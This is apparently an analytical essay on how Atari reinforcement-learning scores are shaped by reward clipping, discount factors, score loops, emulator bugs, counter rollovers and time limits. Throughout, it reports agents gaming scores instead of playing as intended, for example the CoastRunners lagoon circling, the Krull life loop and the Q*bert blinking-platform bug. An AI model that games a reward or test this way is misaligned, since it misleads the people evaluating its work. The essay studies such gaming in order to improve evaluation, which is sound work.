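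In *Back to Basics* (2018), agents learned to play Atari games through evolution strategies, a method that makes random changes to a network and favours the versions that score best. In Seaquest, a submarine game, one agent dived to the bottom and fired left and right without stopping, which occasionally earned points. Human players score far more at Seaquest than DQN did in its early tests, so the agent seems to have settled on this strategy before finding a better one.

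### What happened without clipping

Researchers couldn't just switch clipping off, because it made it easier to use one step size across games. A network adjusts its weights in proportion to its errors, and errors are much larger in a game that awards thousands of points at a time than in one that awards single points. A step size that suits one game may therefore work badly in another. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) measured the typical size of these adjustments in 57 games. With the most extreme 5% of games excluded, this size varied by a factor of more than a million with unclipped rewards, and by almost ten thousand even with clipping.

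Pop-Art keeps a running average $\mu$ and a running spread $\sigma$ of the values the network should predict. Instead of learning each target $Y$ directly, the network learns $(Y-\mu)/\sigma$. Whenever $\mu$ and $\sigma$ change, Pop-Art also adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in points stay the same. With Pop-Art, the variation between games fell to a factor of less than a hundred. Unlike clipping, Pop-Art scales all the rewards in a game together, so 4,000 points remain 40 times as valuable as 100.

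Van Hasselt and colleagues compared two versions of Double DQN, an improved DQN, one trained with clipped rewards and the other with Pop-Art. The Pop-Art version did at least as well on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference was only 0.4 percentage points on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%, but the two versions' scores on individual games differed greatly. The scores below come from episodes of up to 30 minutes.

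| Game | Clipped rewards | Pop-Art | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 5,409 | 49,066 | 12,017 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,711 | 4,964 | 6,952 |
| Kangaroo | 12,992 | 13,150 | 3,035 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 4,753 |
| Time Pilot | 8,339 | 4,870 | 5,229 |
| Video Pinball | 309,942 | 56,287 | 17,668 |
| Star Gunner | 60,142 | 589 | 10,250 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, where a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, the agent trained with clipped rewards had no more incentive to eat ghosts than pellets. The Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts. Clipping had lowered the first agent's score, so the problem was with the learner. Neither agent scored any points in Montezuma's Revenge, as expected if the difficulty was finding the first reward.

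In Time Pilot, a shooting game, the clipped agent by contrast scored higher than the Pop-Art agent. The Pop-Art agent quickly shot the mothership, which earns many points and advances the game to the next level, while the clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything else that moved. Van Hasselt and colleagues explained that both agents used a discount factor of 0.99 and were too short-sighted to account for how advancing would lower their scores in the long run. If they are right, a more far-sighted agent would have had a reason to stay on the early level, and correcting the learner would have raised its score while reducing its progress through the game. A third policy might still advance and score more, and the human tester's 5,229 points don't settle whether one exists.

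*Back to Basics* also trained agents without clipping and found some that pursued large rewards, sometimes at the expense of the game's main objective. Training on true rewards can stop an agent from repeatedly collecting small rewards but lead it to repeatedly collect larger ones. In Alien, one agent picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to where enemies appear and killed them for points as they arrived.

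Later comparisons were less favourable to Pop-Art overall. Hessel and colleagues replaced it with clipping in their 2019 agent, and clipping did significantly better in aggregate. They suggested that, apart from the effect of clipping on the size of the errors, aiming for frequent rewards is a very good heuristic in many Atari games. In several games, including Centipede, the clipped agent got stuck in a poor policy and Pop-Art scored much higher. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single network played all 57 games. With Pop-Art, its median score was 110% of the human level when it trained on clipped rewards and 101% when it trained on true ones. Without Pop-Art, it scored about 60% with clipped rewards and close to zero with true ones.

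Clipping may therefore raise an agent's average score across the benchmark even though it makes the agent play worse in some games. A laboratory that wants the highest median score has little reason to stop using it.

### What happened with a longer horizon

*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) tackled reward size, short horizons and exploration together. The agent trained on unclipped rewards, and a discount factor of 0.999 extended its horizon from about 100 steps to 1,000. A quarter of the examples in each training batch came from recordings of an expert human player, to help the agent find distant rewards.

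Instead of clipping the rewards, they compressed the network's estimates of future reward with the function

$$h(z) = \operatorname{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1}-1\right) + 0.01z.$$

The compression turns 100 into about 10 and 4,000 into about 102, so the larger value is about 10 times the smaller one instead of 40 times. The algorithm reverses the compression before adding a new reward to an estimate, so it adds them in actual game points. Pohlen and colleagues proved that this method leaves the best policy unchanged in games without chance. For games with chance, they could guarantee that the calculation converges only for discount factors below about 0.02, and they used 0.999.

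The long horizon also made training harder. Successive screens look almost alike, so correcting the network's estimate for one moment tends to shift its estimate for the next, and the errors can compound. Pohlen and colleagues added a penalty for changing the next estimate. Without it, the agent learned faster at first, but then its performance collapsed.

With a slightly larger network, the agent beat an average human on 40 of 42 games and was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to complete the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. The table compares it with Rainbow, an earlier agent that combined the main extensions of DQN.

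| Game | Random play | Rainbow | Pohlen and colleagues | Average human | Expert human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 35 | 30 | 211 | 161 | 149 |
| Kangaroo | 100 | 14,638 | 48,599 | 3,035 | 36,300 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 25 | 384 | 27,927 | 4,753 | 34,900 |
| Pitfall | −349 | 0 | 3,998 | 6,464 | 47,821 |

In Bowling, an agent trained on clipped rewards gets the same reward for knocking down one pin with a ball as for knocking down all ten. Rainbow scored below random play in this game.

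These results are good evidence that earlier agents had left many points uncollected, often because of shortcomings in the learning algorithm. They are weaker evidence about the effect of the horizon alone. In tests on six games, Pohlen and colleagues removed the compression, the extra penalty and the demonstrations one at a time, but they didn't try returning the discount factor to 0.99. Removing the demonstrations severely hurt the agent's performance in games with rare rewards, so a long horizon and true rewards were not enough in those games.

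### What agents use now

Compressing the estimates became the dominant way to train on unclipped Atari rewards, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In 2020, Agent57, one of the agents that adopted it, became the first to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games.

Agent57 also used several horizons. It learned a family of 32 policies, each with its own discount factor and its own weight on an extra reward for exploring. A separate controller chose which policy to play, based on the rewards each had earned over whole episodes. MEME, the agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022), kept this design and reached the human benchmark on all 57 games after 390 million frames, compared with 78 billion for Agent57. Such an agent has a good chance of escaping a loop that scores less than finishing. It tries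 long horizons and selects policies by their whole-episode rewards, though this selection would also keep it in a loop that scores more than finishing.

Papers from 2026 mostly keep simpler settings. *Relative Value Learning* uses a discount factor of 0.99 for all 49 of its games. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* trains agents on clipped rewards but reports the true scores. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* leaves the game's rewards unchanged but stores only their signs for training, which has the same effect as clipping. *Decoupling Time and Risk* combines estimates for several discount factors in one agent but still clips the rewards, so in the invented game the agent would compare 150 with 5 no matter how far ahead it looked.

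*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) trains without clipping and raises the discount factor to 0.995. The higher discount factor improved performance on every game tested when combined with separate networks for choosing actions and estimating values, a higher learning rate and larger training batches. But 0.995 would still be too low for the invented game, because the loop would be worth about 616 and finishing about 44. Pop-Art is also still in use. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) multiplied the rewards of Catch, a simple test game, by 1,000. An ordinary agent then learned almost nothing, while the same agent with Pop-Art scored 0.996. With rewards a thousand times smaller than normal, both agents failed.

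These papers each test a particular idea rather than survey the highest-scoring agents of 2026, but they show that a discount factor of 0.99 and clipped rewards remain ordinary choices. An agent with both settings would choose the loop in the invented game whether finishing scored more or less than looping, so its behavior is no evidence that the game's points are badly designed. To show that the scoring is at fault, a researcher would have to add up the points from each alternative, or train an agent that can take the distant reward into account and check whether it still loops.

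## Score loops that a game's own rules allow

Researchers have reported score loops in several real games, but they have rarely worked out how many points finishing the game would have earned. In some cases, other teams' published scores help to estimate that number.

### Gopher, Elevator Action and Krull

Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues (2014), in *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*, evolved neural networks to play 61 Atari games. For each game they let 100 networks play one episode each, bred a new generation from the more successful ones with random changes, and repeated this for 150 generations. They measured a network's success by its total score for the episode, without discounting or reward clipping, so neither can explain the loops the networks found.

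*A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing* reports "infinite score loops" in Gopher, Elevator Action and Krull. Only the cap of 50,000 frames, almost 14 minutes of play, kept the scores finite. The table shows results for networks that received the positions of objects on the screen. CNE evolves only a network's connection strengths, and CMA-ES does the same with a more refined search. NEAT also evolves the network's structure, and HyperNEAT evolves a small network that generates a large one. The planning agents search ahead in the emulator.

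| Game | Random play | Planning | CNE | CMA-ES | NEAT | HyperNEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 213 | 20,560 | 2,588 | 10,428 | 6,092 | 6,252 |
| Elevator Action | 4,027 | 18,100 | 32,460 | 23,320 | 32,820 | 21,600 |
| Krull | 1,780 | 5,037 | 6,102 | 25,909 | 20,338 | 23,890 |

The figures for evolved networks appear to be averages over several runs, so they don't show what the looping networks themselves scored.

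In Gopher, the player is a farmer who protects carrots from a gopher. A project page at the University of Texas at Austin describes a loop that HyperNEAT found, in which the farmer has one carrot left and hits the gopher with a shovel whenever it comes for the carrot. Hausknecht and colleagues thought a person would find this very hard to keep up for long. The loop is a poor example of a score that rewards the wrong thing, because guarding carrots is the player's only task and the game keeps repeating it. The planning agents' average score also suggests that better guarding would have earned more points.

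In Elevator Action, the player is a spy whose task is to collect secret documents in a building and escape at the bottom. The agent that CNE evolved instead repeats a series of timed jumps and ducks that dodges bullets and defeats enemies for points. According to the University of Texas at Austin page, bullets sometimes touch the player and start the death animation, but the player survives, perhaps because of a bug. If the loop depends on that bug, the game's designers did not intend the rules to allow it.

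The agent may not need to see the enemies. Hausknecht and colleagues also evolved networks that received the same random noise in every episode instead of the screen, and those evolved with CNE still scored 30,300 at Elevator Action. The game had no randomness at the time, so a memorised series of moves could work. They didn't report how many points a completed mission would have earned. Other learners don't necessarily find the loop. In tests by Machado and colleagues, DQN averaged 6 points after 200 million frames, far fewer than random play had scored in the earlier experiments.

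Krull follows a fantasy film in which a prince sets out to rescue his bride from a monster's fortress. HyperNEAT found a loop that covers several screens:

1. The player survives the Widow of the Web and receives an extra life.
2. The player rides through the Iron Desert on a Fire Mare and loses a life there.
3. The game returns the player to the web.

The player loses one life in each loop and gets one back, so they can repeat the loop forever. Hausknecht and colleagues thought this was probably a design flaw, because most Atari games award extra lives at score thresholds that grow roughly exponentially.

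Awarding extra lives at increasingly wide score intervals is safer, because evenly spaced awards can let a loop run forever. Suppose each round of a loop earns 10,000 points and uses up one life, and the game awards extra lives at 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 points. A player who starts with three lives gains one in the first, second and fourth rounds but loses one in every round, so the game ends after six rounds, with 60,000 points. If the game awarded a life every 10,000 points instead, the player would replace each lost life and the loop would never end.

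In Krull, three of the four methods averaged more than 20,000 points, while DQN reached only 6,416 after 200 million frames in Machado and colleagues' tests. The planning agents also did badly, and Hausknecht and colleagues explained that the sequence was longer than such agents can look ahead. They gave no figure for rescuing the bride. Kapturowski and colleagues report much higher averages after their longest training, 194,179 for Agent57 and 155,915 for MEME. But they don't describe how these agents played, and an endless loop also earns more points the longer an episode lasts. These figures therefore don't show whether the best policy in Krull finishes the story or keeps returning to the web.

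This kind of play is easy to miss in a score table. In Kung Fu Master, a fourth game in the same experiments, CNE evolved an agent that sat still and attacked the enemies that came to it, without exploring the map. It scored 99,800 points, against a human record of 65,130. Hausknecht and colleagues listed the game among three in which evolved networks had beaten the best human score, and also used it as their example of play that differs greatly from what the designers intended.

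### Kangaroo

The loop in Kangaroo is simpler than the one in Krull. The agent stays on the bottom floor and punches monkeys instead of climbing to rescue the joey.

Delfosse and colleagues noticed this in 2024 while testing agents whose decisions people can inspect. These agents receive a list of objects instead of an image and calculate simple relations between the objects, such as distances and speeds. The researchers trained each design three times for 20 million frames. After training, they converted the agent's network into a decision tree that shows which measurements led to each action.

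The agents that received only the game's points did not complete the level, but their average score of 2,777 was 91% of the human level, counting random play as zero. By score alone, they would seem to play almost as well as a human. Conventional networks, which learned from the screen image, didn't complete the level either and averaged only 790 points on the same version of the game. The agents that also received a reward for moving towards the joey completed the level 100% of the time.

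At each step, the extra reward gives the agent one unit for every pixel it moves in the correct direction along its floor, and a fifth of a unit for every pixel it climbs. The agent loses the same amount for moving back, so it can't build up reward by pacing back and forth. The extra reward doesn't depend on the monkeys.

Some of the change in behaviour may also come from the smaller set of actions. Delfosse and colleagues had removed every action that combined a punch with a direction, so the agent could still punch, but only by pressing the button alone.

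They explained the original behaviour by saying that punching monkeys earns more in total than saving the joey. Later that year, in *HackAtari*, a collection of altered Atari games, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) wrote that agents punch monkeys because the rescue is harder to reach, and also that fighting earns 4.5 times as much as the rescue. If fighting earns more even for a skilled player, the game's scoring is at fault, whereas if the rescue is worth more but hard to reach, the agents are failing to learn.

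*HackAtari* includes a version of Kangaroo with no monkeys and no dangerous coconuts. It is a good test of whether an agent relies on punching for points, because there is nothing to punch and the agent can score only by climbing, collecting fruit and saving the joey.

| Player | Original game | No monkeys or coconuts |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Agents trained on the original | 1,838 | 0 |
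| Agents trained on the altered game | not tested | 0 |

With the dangers removed, humans scored more than six times what the agents had earned in the original game, so playing towards the goal can earn a high score. Agents trained on the altered game scored nothing, even though there were no monkeys to draw them away from the ladders. This is strong evidence that they can't find their way to the joey. In another version that also started the kangaroo on a random floor, agents learned to reach the joey, as one would expect if distance was the obstacle.

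The figure of 4.5 seems to come from comparing agents that fight monkeys in the original game with agents that reach the joey in the version with random starting floors. The second group had no monkeys to fight, so the figure doesn't compare two ways of playing the same game.

Still, the claim that punching earns more points may be true for weak players. A player who usually dies on the way up might well score more by staying down and fighting, much like an agent that finishes the invented level too rarely to outscore the loop. In the original game, where climbing is dangerous, humans scored only about 500 points more than the agents. The human averages come from small groups of at least three people, so the exact difference is unreliable.

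Scores from other experiments also suggest that the punching agents had learned only a little of the game. Hausknecht and colleagues list a human record of 29,700, and Pohlen and colleagues' agent averaged 48,599. The agents in *HackAtari* trained for only 10 million frames. In Machado and colleagues' tests, DQN averaged 299 points after that many frames, 8,879 after 50 million and 12,292 after 200 million.

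More training doesn't necessarily lead to more rescues, however. Delfosse and colleagues' conventional networks scored far higher on an older version of the game, but the published results don't say how often those networks completed the level. The higher scores may have come from climbing or from very efficient punching. Kapturowski and colleagues' agent MEME averaged 15,864 after 200 million frames and only 17,311 after a billion, well below the human record, and the score can't show what limited it.

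*JAXtari* (2026), a suite of modifiable Atari games, would allow a more direct test. One option for Kangaroo penalises the agent for punching monkeys, and another starts it on the second floor. If agents punch monkeys only because the rescue is hard to reach, the penalty alone should leave them with little to do, while the higher start should help them find the joey. If punching is worth more than the rescue, agents should go back to it even after learning the route, unless they are penalised for it.

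### CoastRunners

The best-known score loop comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

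The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat hits them. It steered in a large circle and timed its laps to hit the targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

OpenAI also reported that the agent's score in CoastRunners was higher than anyone could get by completing the course in the normal way, a point the other reports leave open. The measure is therefore at fault, because an agent that learned to race perfectly would have scored less. As in the invented game, an agent might score even more by circling first and finishing at the end, but one that simply races to the finish would still rank below the one that circles.

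The announcement, by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, doesn't give the actual scores, the number of people who played or the length of the episodes, so the 20% figure is difficult to check. Clark and Amodei suggested that a small amount of human feedback might have kept the agent from going in circles, but they didn't report testing this.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about unexpected behaviour in AI systems, mistakenly describes CoastRunners as an Atari game in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE). OpenAI ran the game on Universe, its own software for training and testing agents, and it is not an ALE title. The clearest known example of a loop that scores more than finishing is therefore not evidence about any ALE game. It does show that a commercial-style game can have such a loop without anyone designing it as a trap for agents.

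Dharna and colleagues point out that rewarding a player for picking up objects along a route is a sensible way to encourage progress, but it stops working if the objects come back. They think the agent would probably not have learned to circle forever if the targets had stood elsewhere or the track had no lagoon. The problem depends on the map as well as the scoring rule, so one can't find it by reading the rule alone.

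They describe a similar fault in StarCraft II, a strategy game where researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units. Some of those units have shields that regenerate, and the agents learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again instead of destroying the units. In this case, the researchers had written the reward themselves.

### Road Runner

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird racing through the desert. The goal is to outrun Wile E. Coyote while avoiding hazards such as trucks and land mines, according to the Farama Foundation's *RoadRunner* page. The player earns points by eating seeds and steel shot and by destroying the coyote, according to Gym's *Road Runner* page. The game can be finished, and in *Submission #6392*, a player known as Lobsterzelda used emulator tools to complete all eight levels in under seven minutes without dying.

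*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), citing earlier work, describes an agent that deliberately dies on a game's first level so that it can replay part of the level and collect more points. Presumably, the agent had learned to score in that part and was less successful further on.

The agent loses a life each time it goes through this loop. It starts with three lives, so it can play the same stretch only three times unless it earns extra lives. In Krull, the agent gets the life back during each round, so that loop can go on indefinitely.

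Saunders and colleagues call the behaviour a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the policy would lower the score but a very different policy would raise it. If they are right, the agent should have moved on, and the fault is in its learning. Other agents' scores are consistent with this. Machado and colleagues report an average of 42,028 for DQN after 200 million frames, and Kapturowski and colleagues report 447,833 for MEME after the same number, so there were many more points to earn than most agents had found. However, neither team says which levels its agents reached, so these scores don't prove that progress earns more points than replaying.

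Saunders and colleagues also tested a way to stop such deaths, although they mainly wanted to prevent agents from making dangerous mistakes during training. A person watched the agent for about four and a half hours and blocked any move that was about to kill it on the first level. The researchers then trained a second network to imitate the person and take over the blocking. The death rate fell from about one in 200 frames to one in 10,000 but never reached zero.

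Most of the deaths in that experiment were probably accidents. Saunders and colleagues note that the game already gives agents a reason to stay alive, but the agents never became good enough to learn it. A count of deaths therefore can't show how often an agent was using the exploit. Someone would have to check whether the agent died where it could easily have survived, and then collected the same points again.

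### How common such loops are

The evidence for score loops consists mostly of individual cases that somebody noticed. Hausknecht and colleagues come closest to a count, reporting endless loops in three of 61 games, or about 5%. But they don't describe a systematic search for loops, and they wrote that explaining some of their highest scores would require further analysis of the games played. The three games include Gopher, where the agent was doing the game's intended task, and Elevator Action, where a bug may have helped. Only in Krull did the agent clearly exploit a loop in the game's rules at the expense of its task.

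On the other hand, 5% could be too low. Kangaroo and Road Runner were among the 61 games, but Hausknecht and colleagues reported no loop in either. They counted only loops that could go on forever, which would exclude the one in Road Runner if the agent runs out of lives. Different learning methods also find different loops, so a count using one method would miss some.

Larger collections don't measure how often score loops occur. Dharna and colleagues chose 26 stories from across machine learning because the behaviour was surprising, and did not try to catalogue every case. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) covers all the Atari games in the ALE, but the problems it lists are faults such as games that freeze and point counters that roll over, not loops.

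A useful survey would record how often several kinds of agent complete the task in each game that has one, and compare the scores of agents that don't complete it with the scores of players who do. Delfosse and colleagues' completion rates for Kangaroo provide part of this data for one game. For most of the other games, the published tables contain only points, so an agent that loops can look the same as one that plays well.

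## Scores that rest on errors in the game or the emulator

Some points exist only because of a *bug*, a mistake that makes a program behave in a way its programmers didn't intend. The points for punching a monkey in Kangaroo, by contrast, are deliberate. A bug can add or remove points, and it can be in the original game, the emulator that runs it, or the part of the ALE that reads the score.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories about evolving computer programs and separates bugs from badly chosen rewards. The category "misspecified fitness functions" covers cases where researchers rewarded something other than what they wanted, and "unintended debugging" covers cases where evolution exploited a fault that nobody had known about. In principle, fixing a bug leaves the game as its makers intended, whereas fixing a badly chosen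 reward requires a new scoring rule. But telling the two apart requires knowing what the programmers intended, which is often a guess for a game from the early 1980s.

### Two exploits in Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, enemies chase the player, who hops between platforms. The evolved networks in *Back to Basics* found two unusual ways to score points.

One network collected some points at the start and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right next to it and jumped off the edge. The enemy followed and died too. The network lost a life, but the points for the enemy earned it a new one, so it could keep repeating this.

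Each step seems to follow an ordinary rule: falling costs a life, an enemy's death earns points, and enough points earn a life. As in Krull, the player gets back the life that each round costs. The designers probably never considered how these rules would combine, but that is an oversight in the design, and every part of the program may work as they intended.

The other exploit looks much more like a programming error. After completing the first level, the agent jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game didn't advance to the second round, but the platforms started to blink and the score shot up to nearly a million points by the episode's time limit. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2021) listed 26,172 as the best average score for earlier agents at Q\*bert, and an average human scored 13,455. The researchers who found the exploit called it a bug,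 although they didn't know what caused it.

The network that found the bug couldn't trigger it reliably. The researchers tested each network in 30 games, which differed only in how long the agent did nothing at the start (up to 30 steps). This network got a low score in 22 of them. The table compares it with the two other networks that the same method produced.

| Network | Average score | Standard deviation |
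|---|---|---|
| Found the blinking platforms | 263,242 | 433,050 |
| Better of the other two | 16,673 | 6 |
| Worse of the other two | 5,137 | 4,094 |

The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their average. Here it is larger than the average itself, which makes sense if the scores fall into two distant groups. Suppose the network scores $H$ in a fraction $p = 8/30$ of its games and $L$ in the rest. Then

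$$\text{average} = pH + (1-p)L, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(H-L).$$

The published figures give an $H$ of about 980,000 and an $L$ of about 2,000. (With the other common formula for the standard deviation, $L$ is about 6,500.) So probably none of the 30 games ended near 263,242 points.

By average score, the network that found the bug is almost 16 times as good as the better of the other two. But that second network scored about 16,673 every time, so it would probably have scored higher in most games. The high average is also imprecise, because it depends on how often the bug worked. Its standard error is $433{,}050/\sqrt{30}$, or about 79,000, so another 30 games could easily have given an average of 180,000 or 340,000. The network scored nearly a million in 8 of the 30 games and a few thousand in the rest, which describes it far better than its average does.

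### Keys in Montezuma's Revenge

Players of Montezuma's Revenge need keys to get through its levels, and the key in the first room reappears some time after the player takes it. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) report that Salimans and Chen documented this in 2018. Some of the best agents that Mhammedi and Cohan trained moved back and forth between the first room and the one next to it until the key came back, instead of travelling to distant rooms for more keys. This sometimes let them complete levels faster.

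Mhammedi and Cohan call the reappearing key a feature of the game, although an agent that paces between two rooms looks as if it is exploiting a fault. They have good reason to, because some levels require the first room's key several times, so a player sometimes has to wait for it. The pacing also helps the agent advance, so it isn't a score loop.

They also found a previously undocumented bug in the middle room of each level, the one with a torch and a rolling skull. If the player jumps left from the right-hand rope and touches the skull's platform while carrying a key, the game uses up the key and awards points. The player can then go back to the first room, wait for a new key and repeat the trick forever without leaving the level.

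This loop depends on both the bug and the feature. If keys didn't reappear, the bug would give points only once for each key in the level. Removing the reappearing key would stop the loop but also make some levels impossible to finish.

The bug was a particular problem for Mhammedi and Cohan because their method steers exploration by score. It runs many copies of the game at once, in several groups, and each copy takes largely random actions for a short time. When a copy loses a life, the method replaces it with a duplicate of the surviving copy in its group that has the most points. If several are tied, it picks the one in the least familiar situation. It also regularly moves any group that has fallen behind to the position of the overall leader. A copy that kept collecting points in the middle room would soon become the leader, and the method would move the other copies there.

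To prevent this, they added a check that runs whenever a copy gains points. It has two parts:

1. It compares a small square of the screen, 20 pixels on each side, with stored images of the middle room from different levels.
2. If the room matches, it looks at the area around the rope in the last four frames for the sudden movement of a jump.

If the copy meets both conditions, the program treats it as dead and replaces it with a duplicate of the current leader. The check could also flag a player who earned points legitimately during such a jump. Losing one copy matters little in a search with many, but the error would matter more if evaluators used the same check to correct published scores.

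Mhammedi and Cohan used the check only while searching for good routes. They then trained networks on these routes with the game's original rewards, and those networks averaged 196,312 points, compared with 98,249 for the routes. Since the routes avoided the bug, the networks had no example of it to copy, but their rewards didn't discourage them from using it. Mhammedi and Cohan attribute the especially high scores of their best networks to the reappearing key. Confirming that none of the points came from the middle room would require recordings of the games.

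### Counters that roll over

Some games can't display a million points, so their counters start again from zero. Since the reward is the change in the counter, it goes wrong at that moment. If a player with 999,900 points earns another 200, the counter shows 100, and the reward is

$$100 - 999{,}900 = -999{,}800$$

instead of 200. Each time the counter rolls over, the episode's reported score is a million points too low. An invented example with three agents shows what this does to a ranking.

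| Agent | Points earned | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| Better | 1,050,000 | 50,000 |
| Best | 2,400,000 | 400,000 |

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* reports this rollover in Asterix. Its agent's scores rose to a million and then suddenly collapsed to random values between zero and a million, although the agent was playing almost perfectly. The paper identifies the same pattern in Asterix scores published by two earlier teams, and the same fault in Video Pinball and Defender. The rollover can therefore give a weaker agent the higher score even in Video Pinball, where points are the only goal.

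The agent probably kept playing well because reward clipping made the penalty for rolling over the score counter no larger in training than any other penalty. An agent trained on the full reward would have had a strong incentive to stop scoring just short of a million.

The fault is easy to detect, because none of the 61 games they tested has a genuine reward below −1,000. They advise researchers to watch for very large negative rewards and ignore them. Ignoring the reward in the example above would leave the total only 200 points short, and adding a million to that reward instead would make the total exact.

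Other games may have the same fault. Go-Explore, introduced by Ecoffet and colleagues, begins by searching for high-scoring sequences of play. In several games, the best scores from this search averaged just under a million: 999,975 in Q\*bert, 999,990 in Frostbite, 999,900 in Road Runner and 999,998 in Yars' Revenge. The search recorded the highest score at the end of any episode. If the counter rolls over in these games, a score just below a million is the highest the search could have recorded, however many points it found. Rollover seems the most likely explanation for such similar scores in such different games. The scores don't show how the points were earned, so it isn't clear whether the search in Q\*bert also found the blinking platforms.

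### Go-Explore's two changes

Ecoffet and colleagues made two changes to the game Montezuma's Revenge. Go-Explore keeps an archive of situations it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. The main version returns by loading a saved emulator state, and later trains a network on the best sequences it found. *Policy-based* Go-Explore has to return by playing, so it trains a network from the beginning.

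The first change was a patch for the score's rollover at one million. With the patch and some built-in knowledge of the game, such as the room number and the keys held, the trained networks averaged 1,731,645 points, compared with a human record of 1.2 million. Without the patch, an episode with that score would have counted as 731,645, well below the record. The rollover would also have given the networks a reward of minus one million during training, a huge penalty for playing well, because their rewards were scaled rather than clipped. No earlier agent had come close to a million points in this game, which is probably why nobody had needed the patch before.

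The second change dealt with a bug in the ALE's version of the game, absent from the original, that prevents an agent on its last life from advancing to the next level. Losing a life doesn't reduce the score, and policy-based Go-Explore learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance more quickly. It therefore often reached the treasure room at the end of a level on its last life and got stuck. For policy-based Go-Explore only, Ecoffet and colleagues ended the episode at the first death so that the agent could never reach the treasure room on its last life.

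They argue that this avoids the bug without making the game easier. It makes the game harder in one respect, because the agent has only one life. But it also gives the agent a strong reason to avoid dying, which the points alone don't, and it goes against Machado and colleagues' advice on when to end an episode. It also prevents the agent from sacrificing a life as a tactic, which the original game allows. A more faithful fix would have let the agent advance on its last life.

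### Whether exploits should count

If an evaluator counts every point the game awards, an agent that triggers the blinking platforms in Q\*bert can outscore every agent that plays the game well, and its score mostly measures how often it triggers the bug. Counting every point does avoid arguments about what the programmers intended, and nobody can then dismiss a rival's high score as an exploit. Another reason to count the points is that a person playing the same cartridge could in principle use the same bug.

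Evaluators should correct for the rollover under any policy, even one that counts points gained through errors. The player earned the missing million, the ALE left it out of the total, and adding it back only requires arithmetic. People who keep human records evidently count past the rollover, since the record for Montezuma's Revenge is 1.2 million.

Another option is to repair the game so that scores again reflect the play its designers intended. The case for repair is most convincing when the ALE's version differs from the original, as with the last-life bug, because a human on a real console never encounters the bug. Repair is also hard to object to when a bug stops play altogether. Battle Zone and sometimes Yars' Revenge can freeze in the emulator, and in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended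 the game.

Repairs are riskier when they remove points. Someone who didn't know the later levels of Montezuma's Revenge might well mistake the reappearing key for a bug and remove it. In Q\*bert, nobody knew what caused the blinking platforms, so there was no obvious code to change. Random changes to the agent's actions might make the exploit harder to trigger, but they wouldn't remove it. Repairs also fix only the bugs that someone has noticed, and researchers found the freezes by chance. If each laboratory makes its own repairs, their scores stop being comparable. Each laboratory also has more reason to look for bugs that hold its agent back than for bugs that help it.

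The remaining option is to report scores both with and without the exploit. One reason to prefer this is that, as Lehman and colleagues observe, researchers usually fix such bugs and move on, so knowledge of them spreads by word of mouth or disappears. Publishing an exploit warns other laboratories and provides evidence of what the learning method can find.

Reporting both scores fairly requires training the agent again with the bug removed. Subtracting the exploit's points afterwards could understate the agent's ability, because an agent that spent most of an episode in the middle room might have completed several levels in that time. Retraining takes about a week per game on one graphics processor, by the estimate in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, which is practical for the few games with known bugs but not for all 61.

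It seems best to report scores with and without bugs that add points, and to use shared repairs for bugs that block play or miscount the score. Where retraining is impractical or nobody knows how to remove a bug, evaluators can still separate the episodes in which the agent used it from those in which it didn't. For the Q\*bert network, that would have meant publishing one average for the 8 games with blinking platforms and another for the other 22.

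## How time limits and averages shape the reported score

Even when every point is genuine, a reported score depends on when the experimenter stops the game, which episodes count and how results from dozens of games are combined. Changing these rules can move an agent's reported score from below human level to far above it, even if the agent plays the same way.

### Five minutes, thirty minutes or no limit

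A *frame cap* is the maximum number of screen frames in an episode. The episode ends when the agent reaches the cap, even if the player is still alive. Machado and colleagues used a cap of 18,000 frames, or five minutes of play. Much other work at the time allowed 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes.

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Marin Toromanoff and two colleagues measured how the time limit affects the score. They trained Rainbow for 200 million frames on each game and recorded its average score with a five-minute limit, a 30-minute limit and no limit.

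| Game | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 129,392 | 858,765 | endless |
| Enduro | 370 | 2,333 | 6,044 |
| Video Pinball | 96,345 | 656,572 | 2,197,678 |
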